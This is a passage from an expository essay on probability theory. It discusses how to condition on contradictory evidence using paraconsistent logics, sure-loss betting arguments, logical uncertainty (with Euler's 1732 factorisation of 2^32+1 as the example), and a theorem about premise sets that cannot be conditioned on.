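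The ratio definition also works in related systems. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, derives it for the paraconsistent logic LP. Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026), in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, keep it for a six-valued logic, provided the evidence has positive probability.

One clear advantage over the limit is that this approach gives the same result whether the premises come as a list or as one long sentence, because it doesn't treat all contradictions as equivalent. Given the single sentence "not-r and w and not-w", rain has probability 0, whereas the limit would give rain its prior probability.

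The answer about the road is much less useful. Given r, w and not-w, a wet road has probability 1, and so does a road that isn't wet. The method returns the two reports unchanged, whereas the limit weighs them against the prior and gives 0.75. Someone who used the two probabilities of 1 as prices would pay 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if the road is wet and 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if it isn't, and would lose 1 whether or not the road was wet.

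Williams reports a theorem by Jeff Paris that nonclassical probabilities avoid sure losses if bets pay out according to the logic's own truth values. In LP, both tickets would then pay when the road counts as both wet and not wet. That payout rule could suit a philosopher who believes that some contradictions are true, but it doesn't suit a conflict between two logbooks, where everyone agrees that the road wasn't both.

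Other familiar principles fail too. From "it rained or it snowed" and "it didn't snow", one can no longer infer that it rained, because the evidence about snow may conflict. In a system that Williams describes, with a third truth value that counts as one half, P(A|A) can be 0.5, and a sentence can be probabilistically independent of itself without being certain or impossible.

The method also needs a prior that gives weight to conflicting states. The ten weather observations contain no such states, so a prior based on them makes the ratio 0/0 again. The two logbooks record how often the observers disagree, which supplies the missing weights and is close to the information one would use to estimate error rates.

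This similarity arises because every assignment of this kind comes from an ordinary probability measure over states of information, according to a proof cited in *How to reason with inconsistent probabilistic information?* (2020). So the mathematics is classical, and the contradiction is in the records about the road rather than in the road itself. The model of noisy reports also places the contradiction in the records, but it includes the probability of each report on a wet road and on a dry one. Those probabilities make it possible to draw a conclusion about the road itself.

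Borja Macías and colleagues add a symbol to the language for "the information about A is reliable". In their logic, A and not-A together don't entail everything, but they do if one adds that the information about A is reliable. These three premises together have probability 0, so conditioning on them again requires dividing by zero and is undefined.

### Contradictions that nobody has noticed

A reasoner who hasn't noticed a contradiction can condition on it without any special method. Fermat believed that 2³² + 1 is prime, but in 1732 Euler showed that it is divisible by 641. The statement that it is prime contradicts arithmetic, so a reasoner who knew every consequence of the axioms would give that statement probability 0. Mathematicians before 1732 could reasonably think it likely and ask what else would then be true. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts is called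 *logical uncertainty*.

A reasoner who has not noticed that the premises are inconsistent can assign positive probability to worlds that are in fact impossible, which keeps the denominator, the probability of the premises, above zero. Once the reasoner discovers the contradiction, that probability drops to 0, and all the conclusions that depended on conditioning on the premises lose their support at once.

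Methods based on error rates have the advantage that they don't require knowing whether the premises are consistent, because they count how many are true in each world. A program that has examined only some of the worlds can use the same formula before and after it finds the contradiction, although its answer is provisional until it has found the worlds where the most premises are true.

One might hope for a more general solution, in which a reasoner reserves the probabilities 0 and 1 for what the accepted premises refute or prove. It would then be possible to condition on anything not yet refuted. A theorem rules this out when there can be infinitely many premises. Let P(s|T) be the probability of a sentence s given a consistent set of premises T, and suppose that

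- if T proves that exactly one of several sentences is true, their probabilities add up to 1;
- P(s and r|T) = P(r|T) × P(s|T with r added);
- learning premises that s entails never makes s less probable.

Then some set of premises gives probability 1 to a sentence that it doesn't prove.

The proof starts with a sentence s that the premises leave open. If the probability of s is 0 or 1, there is nothing left to show. Otherwise, the proof introduces a new sentence r₁ that remains undecided if s is true. It then adds either "if s then r₁" or "if s then not-r₁" to the premises, whichever rules out the more probable of the two cases where s is true. This at least halves the odds of s. The proof repeats the step with r₂, r₃ and so on. After twenty steps, the odds are less than a millionth of their original value.

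Since not-s entails every added premise, the third condition prevents the probability of not-s from falling when all the remaining premises are added. After infinitely many steps, s must therefore have probability 0. But s is still consistent with everything accepted so far, because each step leaves some way for it to be true. Anyone who then learns s would have to divide by zero to condition on it.

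The theorem poses little problem for a reasoner with a finite list of reports, since s still has a positive probability after every finite stage of the construction. The infinite list is also contrived. Each new premise depends on the reasoner's probabilities at that point, so a program could write out the list only if it could compute those probabilities.
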